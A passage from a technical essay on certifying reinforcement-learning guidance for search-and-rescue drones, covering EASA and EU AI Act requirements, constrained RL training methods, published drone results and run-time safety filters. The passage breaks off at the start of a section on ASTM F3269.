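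EASA calls the whole system's operating conditions the *operational domain*. The *operational design domain* describes the conditions for the AI part in finer detail. For the valley flight, the operational domain might be daylight, wind up to 10 m/s and a ceiling of 100 metres. The operational design domain would add properties of the network's inputs, such as the amount of blur in the image and the largest error in the satellite-derived position. It must also cover combinations of conditions, because low sun, wet leaves and strong gusts might each be within limits even if training never included all three together.

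EASA (2026), in a paper for the civil aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, suggests that authorities also ask what a system should *not* be used for. Nobody should use the valley policy while a helicopter is in the valley. That limit is easy to write down, but a declared domain is worth very little unless the drone or its crew can notice when conditions fall outside it.

*Learning assurance* is the evidence that the developer trained, tested and implemented the network soundly. Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. For learning assurance, EASA joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, the developer writes requirements for the network, collects and checks the training data, trains the network, and tests it on data not used in training. In the second, the developer converts the network to run on the aircraft's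 computer, checks that the converted version still behaves properly, and verifies it against the requirements.

The second V matters because small onboard computers often need a compressed network, for example one that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. The policy that flies is then slightly different from the one that passed the earlier tests. Each output moves the drone, so small differences can add up over a flight, whereas they usually change nothing when a network labels photographs.

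*Explainability* means giving people enough information about how the network reached its output, and EASA distinguishes two audiences for it. Engineers and accident investigators need a detailed technical record. For the valley policy, that means the exact network version, the logged inputs and the contents of the network's memory. The pilot needs information relevant to the current decision, in time to act on it. A pilot with three seconds to act can't use a written reason for the last turn, but a display of the drone's planned path, with a warning that the wind has left the declared range, might help.

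According to the essay, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system and aims to bound the remaining uncertainty. On a drone, the natural way to do this is to add a conventional monitor that can override the network, as the standard ASTM F3269 describes. EASA also varies the amount of evidence it requires with the risk, which it calls *proportionality*, but every application has to go through the full initial analysis of safety, security and ethics.

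### The AI levels and the pilot's three seconds

EASA classifies AI systems by how much people delegate to them. The descriptions below follow its 2026 paper, and the drone examples are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the AI | On a search drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Cleans up sensor data in the background |
| 1 | Supports a person's perception, analysis or decisions | Marks a possible walker on the pilot's screen |
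| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Steers while the pilot supervises and can override |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no real-time human intervention | Steers while the pilot waits for an alert, or with no pilot involved |

The valley policy is Level 2 if a pilot actually supervises it and Level 3 if the pilot only responds to alarms, even when the network and route are the same. An operator has a good reason to claim Level 2, because the rules for that level are much more developed.

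That claim is questionable. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. A pilot studying a thermal image for a missing person will not reliably catch a bad velocity command in three seconds. Unless something else on the aircraft gives the pilot more time to react, the guidance policy seems to be Level 3 despite the pilot's supervision.

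*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two replacements for continuous supervision at Level 3 in the new draft. A remote person can step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" can monitor it. The oversight system suits the valley better because it can react within the time available.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, argues that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Applied strictly, this would rule out the valley policy and be hard to reconcile with flying behind a ridge, where the radio link may drop. The association has passengers in mind, and a drone can often crash in an empty wood without hurting anyone. Its objection is much stronger for encounters with the helicopter, because the crew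 never agreed to share the valley with a drone flown by a neural network.

The first approvals will probably be for much more modest systems. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway-overrun alerts and then traffic detection as the likely starting points. Neither requires a neural network to steer the aircraft. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez tells Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 at Level 2 or Level 3A, where a human can still override the AI. This forecast is second-hand, and unmanned aircraft may not follow the same timetable as airliners.

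### Which European documents cover RL

Nothing that EASA has adopted sets out how to assure a policy trained by RL. Its documents are getting closer:

| Document | Date | Status | Covers RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance, not binding | No |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | No |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August | Yes |
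| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Still to come on 10 September 2026 | Not settled |

EASA uses concept papers to set out its early thinking about future rules. In Issue 02, it offers objectives for Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning, but states that they are not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that meeting them does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply the material in a particular certification project. The 283-page document works through cases such as visual landing guidance, automatic taxiing and corrosion control, but not a drone that steers itself.

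NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards actual requirements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning (the latter finds patterns in unlabelled data) at Levels 1 and 2, with RL to follow later. EASA does count RL as machine learning. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, includes RL in its definition of machine learning. The valley policy therefore falls outside the proposal because it learned through RL, and perhaps also because of its level.

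The proposal would also exclude the most critical uses of AI at first, a limit that EASA told Halldale is deliberate. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency also wants room for "controlled experimentation". That seems sensible, and a university testing a search policy over an empty valley is a good candidate for such experimentation.

EASA (2026) announced that the draft of Issue 03 adds RL, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. The announcement does not list any objectives for RL. Because this is a consultation draft of non-binding guidance, a developer can use it to prepare but can't claim compliance with a rule.

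The second proposal will have to connect the general framework to each branch of aviation, including drones. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that on 10 September EASA had yet to respond to the comments on the first proposal. EASA also has competing priorities. Its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) contains 69 active rulemaking tasks and a new priority on simplification, which EASA expects to reduce the number of regulatory documents it produces.

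Until then, the applicant and the national authority have to agree on what evidence is needed. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions. This is clearly right for an RL policy, because otherwise the applicant could run half a billion training steps before learning that the authority doesn't accept the simulator.

### How the EU AI Act reaches a drone

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These requirements, set out in Chapter III, Section 2, include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A network that steers an aircraft seems to fall clearly into this category.

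The EU AI Act regulates AI in drones indirectly, through aviation law. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two groups. Makers of products covered by Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements (Chapter III, Section 2) directly. The laws in Section B deal with AI through their own rules. They include the basic aviation regulation, so far as it covers the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft, their parts and their remote-control equipment. Article 108 amends that regulation to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules about AI in safety components.

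This puts the duty on the people who write aviation rules, so it will affect a drone designer only when those rules change. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, lists the regulations to amend, including 2019/945 on drone products, 2019/947 on drone operations, and the rules on drone airworthiness. The amendments could therefore extend the duty to the valley flight, but EASA still has to write them and the Commission has to adopt them.

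Two gaps could remain. The Act treats a safety component as high-risk through this route only if the product must also undergo third-party assessment. At SAIL III, an authority can accept the designer's own statement about system safety, so a designer could argue that this condition is not met. That argument is harder to make at SAIL IV, where EASA verifies the design. The second gap is that requirements imposed through aviation law presumably do not cover operations outside it, such as a fire brigade's search in a country that has not opted in.

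### The American roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing methods, so it contains nothing a developer could test a learned policy against. The FAA wants to work within existing aviation safety requirements, begin with lower-risk uses, and gain experience before moving to higher-risk ones. The agency also tells engineers to avoid describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and operate the aircraft.

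Both regulators want industry to supply much of the detail. G-34/WG-114, a joint working group of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE, has been writing a process standard for AI in aviation (SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324). In 2024, EASA described the standard as still under development and planned to use it when completing its methods of compliance. Waller later named the group as one of EASA's collaborators.

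The group wrote its first edition for supervised learning that finishes before the aircraft flies. A developer of the valley policy could use that edition's methods for managing data and converting the network, but could not cite it as a standard for RL.

### Learned and learning systems

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing while in use. Evidence about a learned system therefore still describes the system in service, whereas tests of a learning system describe an earlier version.

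EASA also rules out continuous learning during operation in certified environments, it told Halldale. Developers have to retrain offline and introduce each update through a controlled, documented change, while operators monitor the system for signs of declining performance.

RL developers can accidentally deploy a function that keeps changing even though its weights are frozen. Many training programs rescale each input using a running average of past values. If that average keeps updating after deployment, the same camera image gradually produces different commands. The developer has to freeze the average along with the weights.

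A policy with a memory is a harder case. Its weights are frozen, so it still counts as learned in the ordinary sense, but its memory changes during every flight by design. Training can teach the policy to use that memory to adapt, for instance by estimating the wind's strength from the last few seconds of flight. A reasonable approach is to reset the memory before every flight, limit how far back it reaches, and test the policy with long sequences of events.

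A rescue service could record its searches, retrain its policy every month and load the new network onto its drones. This is allowed in principle because the learning happens offline. But one drone flying eight hours a day would need 375 days to collect the 3,000 failure-free test hours for SAIL III. If every retraining resets the count, no monthly version would reach 3,000 hours at that rate.

The operator could update less often or use more drones. A better approach is to base as much of the safety case as possible on parts that retraining does not change, such as the autopilot and an independent monitor. The new policy would still need testing, but the flight's safety would depend less on it.

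### What a policy needs that an image classifier does not

Applying the general objectives to the valley policy shows where RL needs its own.

Reviewers should check a policy's inputs before its training, because training cannot teach the policy to keep away from a helicopter if none of its inputs reveal the helicopter's position. For each hazard, they should be able to identify an input that reveals it or a separate component that handles it. The valley policy as described fails this check for the helicopter, so the drone needs another way to detect and avoid traffic.

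The reward needs the same treatment because it is the closest thing the policy has to a specification. A developer may change it a dozen times to speed up training, and it can omit a hazard, as the wildfire reward omitted other aircraft. An objective for RL should require the developer to record every change to the reward, connect each safety requirement to a reward term, a hard limit or another component, and look for ways the policy could score well while flying badly. In the valley example, the developer would check what the policy does when the walker's most likely location is right beside the edge of the drone's permitted volume.

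EASA's expectations about data are hard to apply to RL. It expects training, validation and test data to represent real operating conditions and to be independent of each other. In supervised learning, a developer can keep these datasets fixed and separate, but an RL policy produces its own data by flying in a simulator, so the data change with the policy. The developer therefore has to control the simulator and its scenarios.

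Testing a policy independently of its training is difficult. A thousand new simulated valleys are not independent tests if they use the same faulty gust model as the training simulator, because the policy was trained with that fault and will pass. Independent tests need something from outside that simulator, such as measured wind, a simulator built by another team, or the aircraft itself.

The same applies to AI used as a training aid. EASA proposes requiring qualification for a tool when people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without independently checking it. By that logic, the vision-language model that scored camera views for the wildfire policy would need either qualification or a check on its scores. The simplest answer is to test the finished policy thoroughly enough that the quality of the scores no longer matters, but such thorough testing is difficult.

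The developer also has to measure whole flights rather than accuracy per decision. At five commands a second, the valley policy issues 18,000 an hour, so even if 99.99% were good, there would be nearly two bad ones every hour. The drone would recover from most of them at the next command, but some would carry it into a situation that it rarely met in training, where the next command is more likely to be bad too. The allowance of one technical loss of control per ten thousand flight hours corresponds to one per 180 million commands.

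Finally, the developer must test the exact policy that will fly. Developers normally switch off the random actions used in training before deployment, so the training scores come from a noisier policy than the one on the aircraft. Repeating the training with different random numbers can also produce policies that behave quite differently. If a team trains ten policies and picks the one with the highest scores, those scores are partly due to luck, so the team needs new tests to find out how good the policy is.

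Service experience could help. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal work to gather real data. On the valley drone, the policy would calculate commands while a pilot flew. This would reveal many odd commands at no risk, but not what those commands would cause, because the pilot's choices determine the policy's next inputs.

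### Should lives saved count?

Conventional certification is based on what happens when a system fails, so the lives a search drone is meant to save don't count in its favor. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Issue 03 would change this through a *net safety benefit*. An AI system that demonstrably made operations safer overall could qualify for a required assurance level one step lower. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set floor, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case.

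The essay is the only source for this account. EASA does not mention the idea in its announcement of the draft or in its September paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, though it acknowledges in the paper that some AI applications reduce existing risks. It also states there that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The idea is compatible with that statement if the reduction affects only the amount of evidence, but less evidence means less confidence that the failure rate is low. In DO-178C, going from Level B to Level C removes only seven objectives, but the number that someone independent must check falls from 18 to 5.

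In rescue, the benefit of a better search policy can far outweigh the added risk from weaker assurance. Suppose teams fly a thousand one-hour searches. At the target of one death on the ground per million flight hours, those flights would be expected to kill 0.001 people, or 0.01 if weaker assurance made the drone ten times more dangerous. A policy that saved one additional walker in those searches would save about a hundred times as many people as the drones would be expected to kill. Rescue services already accept this kind of trade-off when they send a crewed helicopter into bad weather. Refusing to accept it for drones means that some walkers die so that the drones can meet a stricter certification standard.

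To judge whether the learned policy would save that walker, we should compare it with the same drone flying a conventional search. Reaching an emergency before the ground units is a benefit of using a drone, however it is steered. The best evidence so far for the learning is the higher find rate that Ewers and colleagues reported in simulation only.

That improvement also came from mission planning, whereas the valley policy does guidance. A team could let a network choose the search area, have a conventional system fly the drone there, and keep most of the benefit without asking anyone to accept weaker evidence about guidance. This seems to be the strongest practical argument against the credit.

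It also matters that the walker gains while the helicopter crew and the residents are exposed to the risk. The crew's work saves lives too, so a collision could also leave the walker without the helicopter. Adding everyone into a single total hides who bears the risk, and the separate air and ground targets prevent this.

It is unclear whether finding a lost walker would count as making operations safer. The phrase could mean only reducing aviation accidents, in which case finding people would not qualify a drone for the reported reduction. That reduction also applies to the assurance levels of crewed aviation, and it has no obvious equivalent at SAIL III, where the requirements for the drone's design are already light.

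The credit makes most sense when the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. A network that spots helicopters earlier than any conventional sensor protects their crews, and even an imperfect one may well be better than none, as long as the drone's other protections stay in place. There is little case for relaxing the evidence requirements for a policy that only searches faster.

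## Guarantees built into training

Developers can start building the missing evidence during training by making safety part of the training problem. They usually subtract points from the reward when the drone behaves dangerously, as several of the studies described earlier did. A stricter way is to count dangerous events separately and train the policy under a limit on that count. This limit can have the same units as a SAIL rate, so an assessor can compare the two.

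### Why a penalty is a weak requirement

A penalty only puts a price on a collision, and gains elsewhere can exceed it. Suppose the valley policy earns points for each new area it views and loses 100 points for hitting a tree. A gap between two stands of trees leads to ground worth 3 points, and flying through it carries a 2% risk of a crash. A crash also ends the flight, which would otherwise have earned another 40 points. Flying through the gap raises the expected reward when

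$$g>p\,(K+V)$$

Here g is the gain, p the probability of a crash, K the penalty and V the reward that the rest of the flight would bring. The right-hand side is 0.02 × 140 = 2.8, so the policy that maximizes this reward flies through the gap. V shrinks as the flight goes on, so a policy with information about how much of the flight remains may learn to fly through gaps near the end that it would avoid at the start.

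The formula does not include a limit on the number of collisions. A developer who wants at most one collision in 2,000 flights has to guess which value of K will produce that rate, and the right value changes with the density of the forest and with every other term in the reward.

A very large penalty can stop a robot from learning its task. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a circle wider than its permitted area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot badly violated the safety constraint, while with a weight of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

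Some developers change the penalty weight during training. *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient UAV-ISAC in Post-Disaster Search-and-Rescue Operations* (2026) raises it from 0.5 to 5.0. The mission has a hard requirement on radio communication, but in the reward this requirement is a term that other gains can outweigh.

### Putting a limit on danger

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) separates the two quantities. The developer defines a cost c alongside the reward and looks for the policy that solves

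$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_{t+1}\right]\le d$$

J is the expected reward as before, J_C is the expected total cost of a flight, and d is the limit on J_C. For the valley flight, the cost could be 1 when the drone hits something or leaves its operational volume, and 0 at every other step. If the simulated flight ends at that point, J_C is the share of flights that end in one of those events. Extra search coverage cannot make up for a J_C above d.

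Achiam and colleagues discount future costs in the same way as rewards, so quoting their limit in a safety case can be misleading. With a discount factor of 0.99 and five commands a second, a collision one minute into the flight counts for only 5% as much as a collision at take-off. After half an hour, a collision counts for almost nothing. The formula above therefore omits the discount.

For a small problem with a known model, such as a drone in a 25-cell room, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. A neural network that flies from camera images is far too large for this method, so developers use approximate ones.

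### The Lagrangian method

The most common approximation folds the limit back into a single score:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The number λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, sets how many points of reward one unit of cost takes away. Training repeats three steps:

1. Fly a batch of simulated flights with the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
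2. Adjust the network to raise the score, with λ held fixed.
3. Raise λ if the average cost was above the limit, or lower it if the cost was below, but never below zero.

The third step follows the rule

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat{J}_C-d)\bigr)$$

where Ĵ_C is the measured average cost and η sets how quickly λ moves. Say λ is 10, η is 100 and the limit is 0.01, or one collision per hundred flights. If 30 of 1,000 simulated flights end in a collision, the measured cost is 0.03 and λ rises to 12. If the next batch has only 5 collisions, λ falls to 11.5.

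The policy is therefore still trained against a penalty at every step, but the developer chooses the limit and the training algorithm searches for the penalty weight.

The search can go wrong because λ changes only after costs have appeared. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that the method does not guarantee that costs stay within the limit until training has converged. Achiam and colleagues saw costs spike when their four-legged robot learned to run, because the new skill created danger faster than λ could rise. In simpler tasks, they also tried starting λ at 1,000, which kept costs down but could greatly reduce the reward. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a feedback controller to regulate λ and reports less oscillation in simulation.

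### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues introduced, checks the limit before each update. It uses flights by the current policy to predict the reward and cost of slightly different policies. These predictions are reliable only for policies close to the current one, so CPO searches within a *trust region*, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by no more than a small amount δ on average. The update is

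$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ &\mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\\ \text{subject to}\quad &J_C(\pi_k)+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\le d\\ &\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta\end{aligned}$$

The *advantage* A measures how much more reward an action brings than the current policy averages in the same situation, and A_C does the same for cost. The first condition keeps the predicted cost under the limit, and the second keeps the new policy inside the trust region. If no policy in the region meets the limit, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce the cost.

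Because the prediction can be wrong, the new policy may still exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the excess:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε_C is the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any situation. With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the fraction equals 1,400 times ε_C. If the new policy's actions change the expected cost by 0.01 in the worst situation, the bound allows 14 collisions per flight above the limit. A flight that ends at its first collision can't have 14, so the bound is correct but useless as evidence for the valley policy.

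In practice, CPO did much better than its bound. It kept costs close to the limit throughout training on the simulated robots, while the Lagrangian method frequently over- or under-corrected. Keeping costs near the limit during training matters most on real hardware, and much less for the valley policy, which learns in a simulator.

In the simplest tasks, CPO brought the cost almost exactly to the limit, d, and held it there. When riskier behavior earns more reward, training pushes the policy to that limit, so a developer should expect a collision rate of about d rather than well below it.

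### What limit the valley flight would need

One expected collision per hundred flights sounds strict. But if each flight lasts half an hour, the rate is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.5\ \text{hours}}=0.02\ \text{per flight hour}$$

SAIL III allows the valley flight 0.001 losses of control per flight hour from all causes, of which the technical share is 0.0001. This limit is 20 times too high for the overall rate and 200 times too high for the technical share. To match the overall rate, d would have to be 0.0005, or one event in 2,000 flights. Matching the technical share would require one in 20,000.

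A lower limit is easy to set, but it gives the training very little to learn from. If the limit is one collision in 2,000 flights and the policy just meets it, about 95% of 100-flight batches contain no collision, and λ drifts down. A batch with one collision then shows a cost 20 times the limit, and λ jumps. The network that predicts future cost also has almost no examples of collisions to learn from.

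Developers therefore add costs for situations that come before a collision. Achiam and colleagues added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state. A drone developer might count every pass within three metres of a tree. This helps training a lot. However, a limit on near misses also limits collisions only if someone has measured the ratio of near misses to collisions, and that ratio may change with a new version of the policy.

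### Limits on the worst flights

Frequent small problems and rare disasters can have the same average cost. Suppose the cost is the distance a drone intrudes into a 5-metre margin around trees. One policy intrudes 10 centimetres on every flight. Another keeps the full margin on 98 flights out of 100 and hits a tree on the other two, intruding the full 5 metres each time. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 metres, so they are equally safe under a CMDP.

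*Value at risk* (VaR) is the cost that only a chosen share of flights exceeds, such as the worst 5%. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost within that worst share. At the 5% level, the policy that always cuts the corner slightly has a CVaR of 0.1 metres. The policy that sometimes crashes has a CVaR of 2 metres, because two in five of its worst flights have a cost of 5 metres and the rest have none. A CVaR limit of half a metre would rule out the second policy.

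*Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows the effect on a 4 by 4 grid of snow and ice. Each snow tile has a cost of 2. Each ice tile has a cost of 0.5 plus a 10% chance of a slip that adds 10, for an average of 1.5. CPO, which limits the average cost, learned to cross the ice. The paper's own method required the total cost to stay below 15 in 95% of attempts and switched entirely to the snow. A method with a CVaR limit met the requirement on average but still had some violations.

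Tangri and Calliess estimate the risk from the mean and variance of the cost, using an inequality that holds for any distribution. This lets the policy learn caution without first experiencing failures, but it requires a large margin. For a 5% risk, the cost threshold must be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average cost, compared with 1.6 if costs followed a bell curve. For a risk of one flight in 2,000, it must be about 45 standard deviations above, which may make the policy too cautious to search much of the valley.

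Neither VaR nor CVaR helps with the basic SAIL comparison. If the cost is 1 for a loss of control and 0 otherwise, a VaR limit restricts the probability of a loss, which a limit on expected cost already does. CVaR only changes the scale. With a 1% collision rate, the CVaR over the worst 5% of flights is 0.2, which is 1% divided by 5%. Tangri and Calliess themselves call CVaR potentially unintuitive for yes-or-no failures. These limits are worth using when severity varies, for instance with the speed at impact or the distance flown outside the permitted volume. The developer can then make a claim about how severe the worst flights are, which an ordinary CMDP doesn't support.

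### Training for wind and sensor error

A policy that trains only in calm air with perfect sensors has stayed within its limit only in those conditions. The simplest remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which the program draws a new wind, aircraft mass, camera delay and position error from chosen ranges for each simulated flight. The claim that the policy stays within its limit then covers those ranges, but still only as an average over them.

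A policy can meet a limit on its average crash rate and still have a serious weakness. If 80% of the training flights are calm and none of those crash, while the other 20% have strong gusts and 5% of those crash, the overall rate is 1% and the policy meets a limit of 0.01. A rescue team that flies in strong gusts 60% of the time would crash on 3% of its flights, or 0.06 times per flight hour. A CMDP can have several limits at once, so the developer can set one for each band of wind strength, which seems well worth the extra training time.

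The type of error matters as much as its size. Many simulators add a new random error to the position at every step, and these errors largely cancel out over a second or two, especially if the policy has a memory. In a steep valley, blocked satellite signals might shift the position by the same ten metres for a whole minute. A policy trained only with random errors has not been trained to handle such a persistent shift.

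*Adversarial training* looks for the worst case instead. A second program chooses the disturbances, within a permitted set W, to make the policy fail. In its strict form, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w\in W}J(\pi,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{w\in W}J_C(\pi,w)\le d$$

If training solved this exactly, the limit would hold for every disturbance in W, however often each one occurs, so the team would not need to know how windy its flights will be on average. In practice, the adversary is usually another learned network, which may miss a gust that would cause a crash. The team can therefore claim only that the adversary found no disturbance in W that pushed the expected cost above the limit.

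The developer should take W from the operational design domain, so that training conditions match those in the declaration. If W includes gusts stronger than the motors can resist, no policy can meet the limit, and training may produce a drone that barely moves. If W leaves out the updraft above a fire, the result is of little use to a fire crew.

### Results on drones

*Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to the valley flight. A simulated drone crosses a flat 40-metre square with up to 300 randomly placed cylinders representing trees. As in the valley example, the policy outputs velocity commands and a conventional controller carries them out. The drone's main sensor is a laser scanner with a range of 4 metres.

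The reward already contained a 50-point penalty for a collision and a term for keeping away from obstacles. With 300 obstacles, the policy trained on this reward alone reached the goal without a collision on 66.4% of flights. Adding a Lagrangian cost limit raised that to 86.7%, and starting the training on sparser forests raised it to 94.5%. The limit therefore improved mission performance, which makes sense when crashes are the main reason drones fail to reach the goal.

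Zhang and colleagues define a collision rate but publish only success rates, so some of the failures may have been flights that ran out of time rather than collisions. They also don't report the number of test flights, but every success rate in their tables is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 flights per setting. If so, the best policy failed on 7 of 128 flights in the densest forest, which is far too often for an unsupervised drone.

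Their limit applies to a measure that combines collisions with the drone's closeness to obstacles, averaged over each step, so it doesn't convert into collisions per hour. The tests also had no sensor noise or wind. In the densest forest, success dropped noticeably above 8 m/s. At the valley drone's top speed of 15 m/s, a 4-metre sensor range would give it about a quarter of a second to react.

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, ran a larger test that compares limits with penalties directly. Their policy controls thrust and rotation, a lower level than guidance, and receives the exact position of every obstacle. They trained it through a simulator that can calculate how each network weight affects the flight, which ordinary RL has to estimate by trial and error. The multiplier works as described above. Each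 policy flew the same 10,240 simulated flights around four wide cylinders:

| Training | Flights with a collision | Flights that reached the goal | Task cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty weight 4 | 99.23% | 100% | 0.34 |
| Fixed penalty weight 16 | 8.66% | 67.9% | 6.76 |
| Fixed penalty weight 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% | 12.05 |
| Adjustable multiplier | 0.44% | 100% | 1.17 |
| B2N, an earlier penalty design | 0% | 100% | 1.70 |

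The task cost measures how far the drone departed from the requested velocity and how roughly it flew. A flight could count as reaching the goal even if the drone passed through a cylinder on the way. This is why, with the lightest penalty, the drone reached the goal on every flight despite colliding on 99.23% of them.

The multiplier started at 8 and settled at 2.29, below the fixed weight of 4 that produced collisions on nearly every flight. The high early values probably pushed the policy towards routes around the obstacles, which it kept after the multiplier fell. If so, a developer can't reproduce the result by using the final value as a fixed weight in an ordinary reward. The evidence has to include a record of the whole training run.

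B2N weakens the case for limits, because its well-chosen penalty resulted in no collisions. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) also cites work in which penalties produced safer behaviour without the drawbacks of constrained methods. Under the conditions that B2N trained for, the policy with the adjustable multiplier had a 31% lower task cost but had collisions on 45 flights. In a harder test with eight obstacles and narrower gaps, B2N reached the goal on only 58.3% of flights, against 99.0% for the policy with the multiplier.

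The collision figures also understate how often a drone would hit something, because Tan and colleagues count a collision only when the drone's centre enters an obstacle. On one flight in twenty, the centre of the drone with the adjustable multiplier came within 1.8 centimetres of an obstacle or went inside it. The valley drone is 1.5 metres across and would have hit the obstacle on all of those flights. A developer would have to enlarge every obstacle in the policy's input by at least half the drone's width and repeat the test.

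Even on the generous count, 45 collisions in 10,240 flights of 18 seconds come to about 0.9 per flight hour. The routes were deliberately obstructed, so a search above the treetops should have far fewer collisions, but 0.9 is nearly a thousand times 0.001. Tan and colleagues also flew the policy on a real quadrotor, in a space where cameras tracked its position, while Zhang and colleagues worked only in simulation.

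### Outside the training conditions

The main objection to relying on these methods comes from Krasowski's doctoral thesis, *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning with Formal Methods* (2024), which classes both reward penalties and Lagrangian limits as "soft constraints". She argues that they achieve safety only in expectation and guarantee nothing in situations that the training did not include. She sees it as an advantage that they need no model of the system, and considers them suitable for tasks where a violation is not catastrophic. That might include flights where a drone risks only hitting a tree in an empty wood, but not flights where it could collide with the rescue helicopter.

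The results from Tan and colleagues support her. They trained the policy to keep its combined safety cost below 0.35, but the cost averaged 0.571 on the test flights. Training used randomly chosen starts and goals, whereas all of the test routes were obstructed, so a modest change in the mix of flights was enough to push the cost over the limit. In the harder test with eight obstacles, the drone's centre went at least 19 centimetres into an obstacle on one flight in twenty. The collision rate was therefore at least 5%, over ten times the rate in the main test.

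The mathematical guarantee also does not fully cover the trained network. Tan and colleagues prove that their method converges to a policy that meets the limit, but the proof assumes endless training with step sizes that shrink in a particular way. The actual training stopped after 20,000 rounds and used settings chosen for practical reasons. Even under the ideal assumptions, the theorem establishes only that training keeps returning to policies that nearly meet the limit, not that the policy the developer saves is one of them.

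The best reply is that a constrained policy gives the next layer of protection less to do. A *safety filter* is a component that checks each command during flight and replaces dangerous ones. If the policy alone would cause a loss of control at a rate r, and the filter misses a fraction q of those cases, the remaining rate is

$$r_{\text{remaining}}=r\,q$$

A policy that actually achieved a rate of 0.02 per flight hour would need a filter that misses no more than one case in 20 to reach 0.001, or one in 200 to reach 0.0001. If an unconstrained policy were ten times worse, the filter could miss only one case in 200 or one in 2,000 to meet the same targets. Constrained training is worth doing even though its guarantee is weak, because it takes much less effort than proving that a filter is ten times more reliable.

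Neither drone study ran its policies behind a filter, so the size of this benefit on a real search drone is unknown. The multiplication also works only if q is the miss rate for the dangerous situations this policy creates. Constrained training removes the dangers the simulator contained, so the remaining ones will tend to be those the simulator got wrong. For example, if the satellite position is off by ten metres, a filter that uses the same position will be wrong at the same time as the policy.

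## Safety filters that override the learned controller in flight

Constrained training can make dangerous commands rarer, but some will remain. A safety filter corrects or replaces them during flight, before they reach the autopilot. Engineers call this pairing of an untrusted controller with a simpler, trusted filter *run-time assurance*.

Safety filters of this kind already protect human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. His jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, saving the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS works from the jet's motion and a terrain map, so it can do its job when the pilot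 is unconscious or distracted, or when a neural network is flying.

### What ASTM F3269 asks engineers to trust

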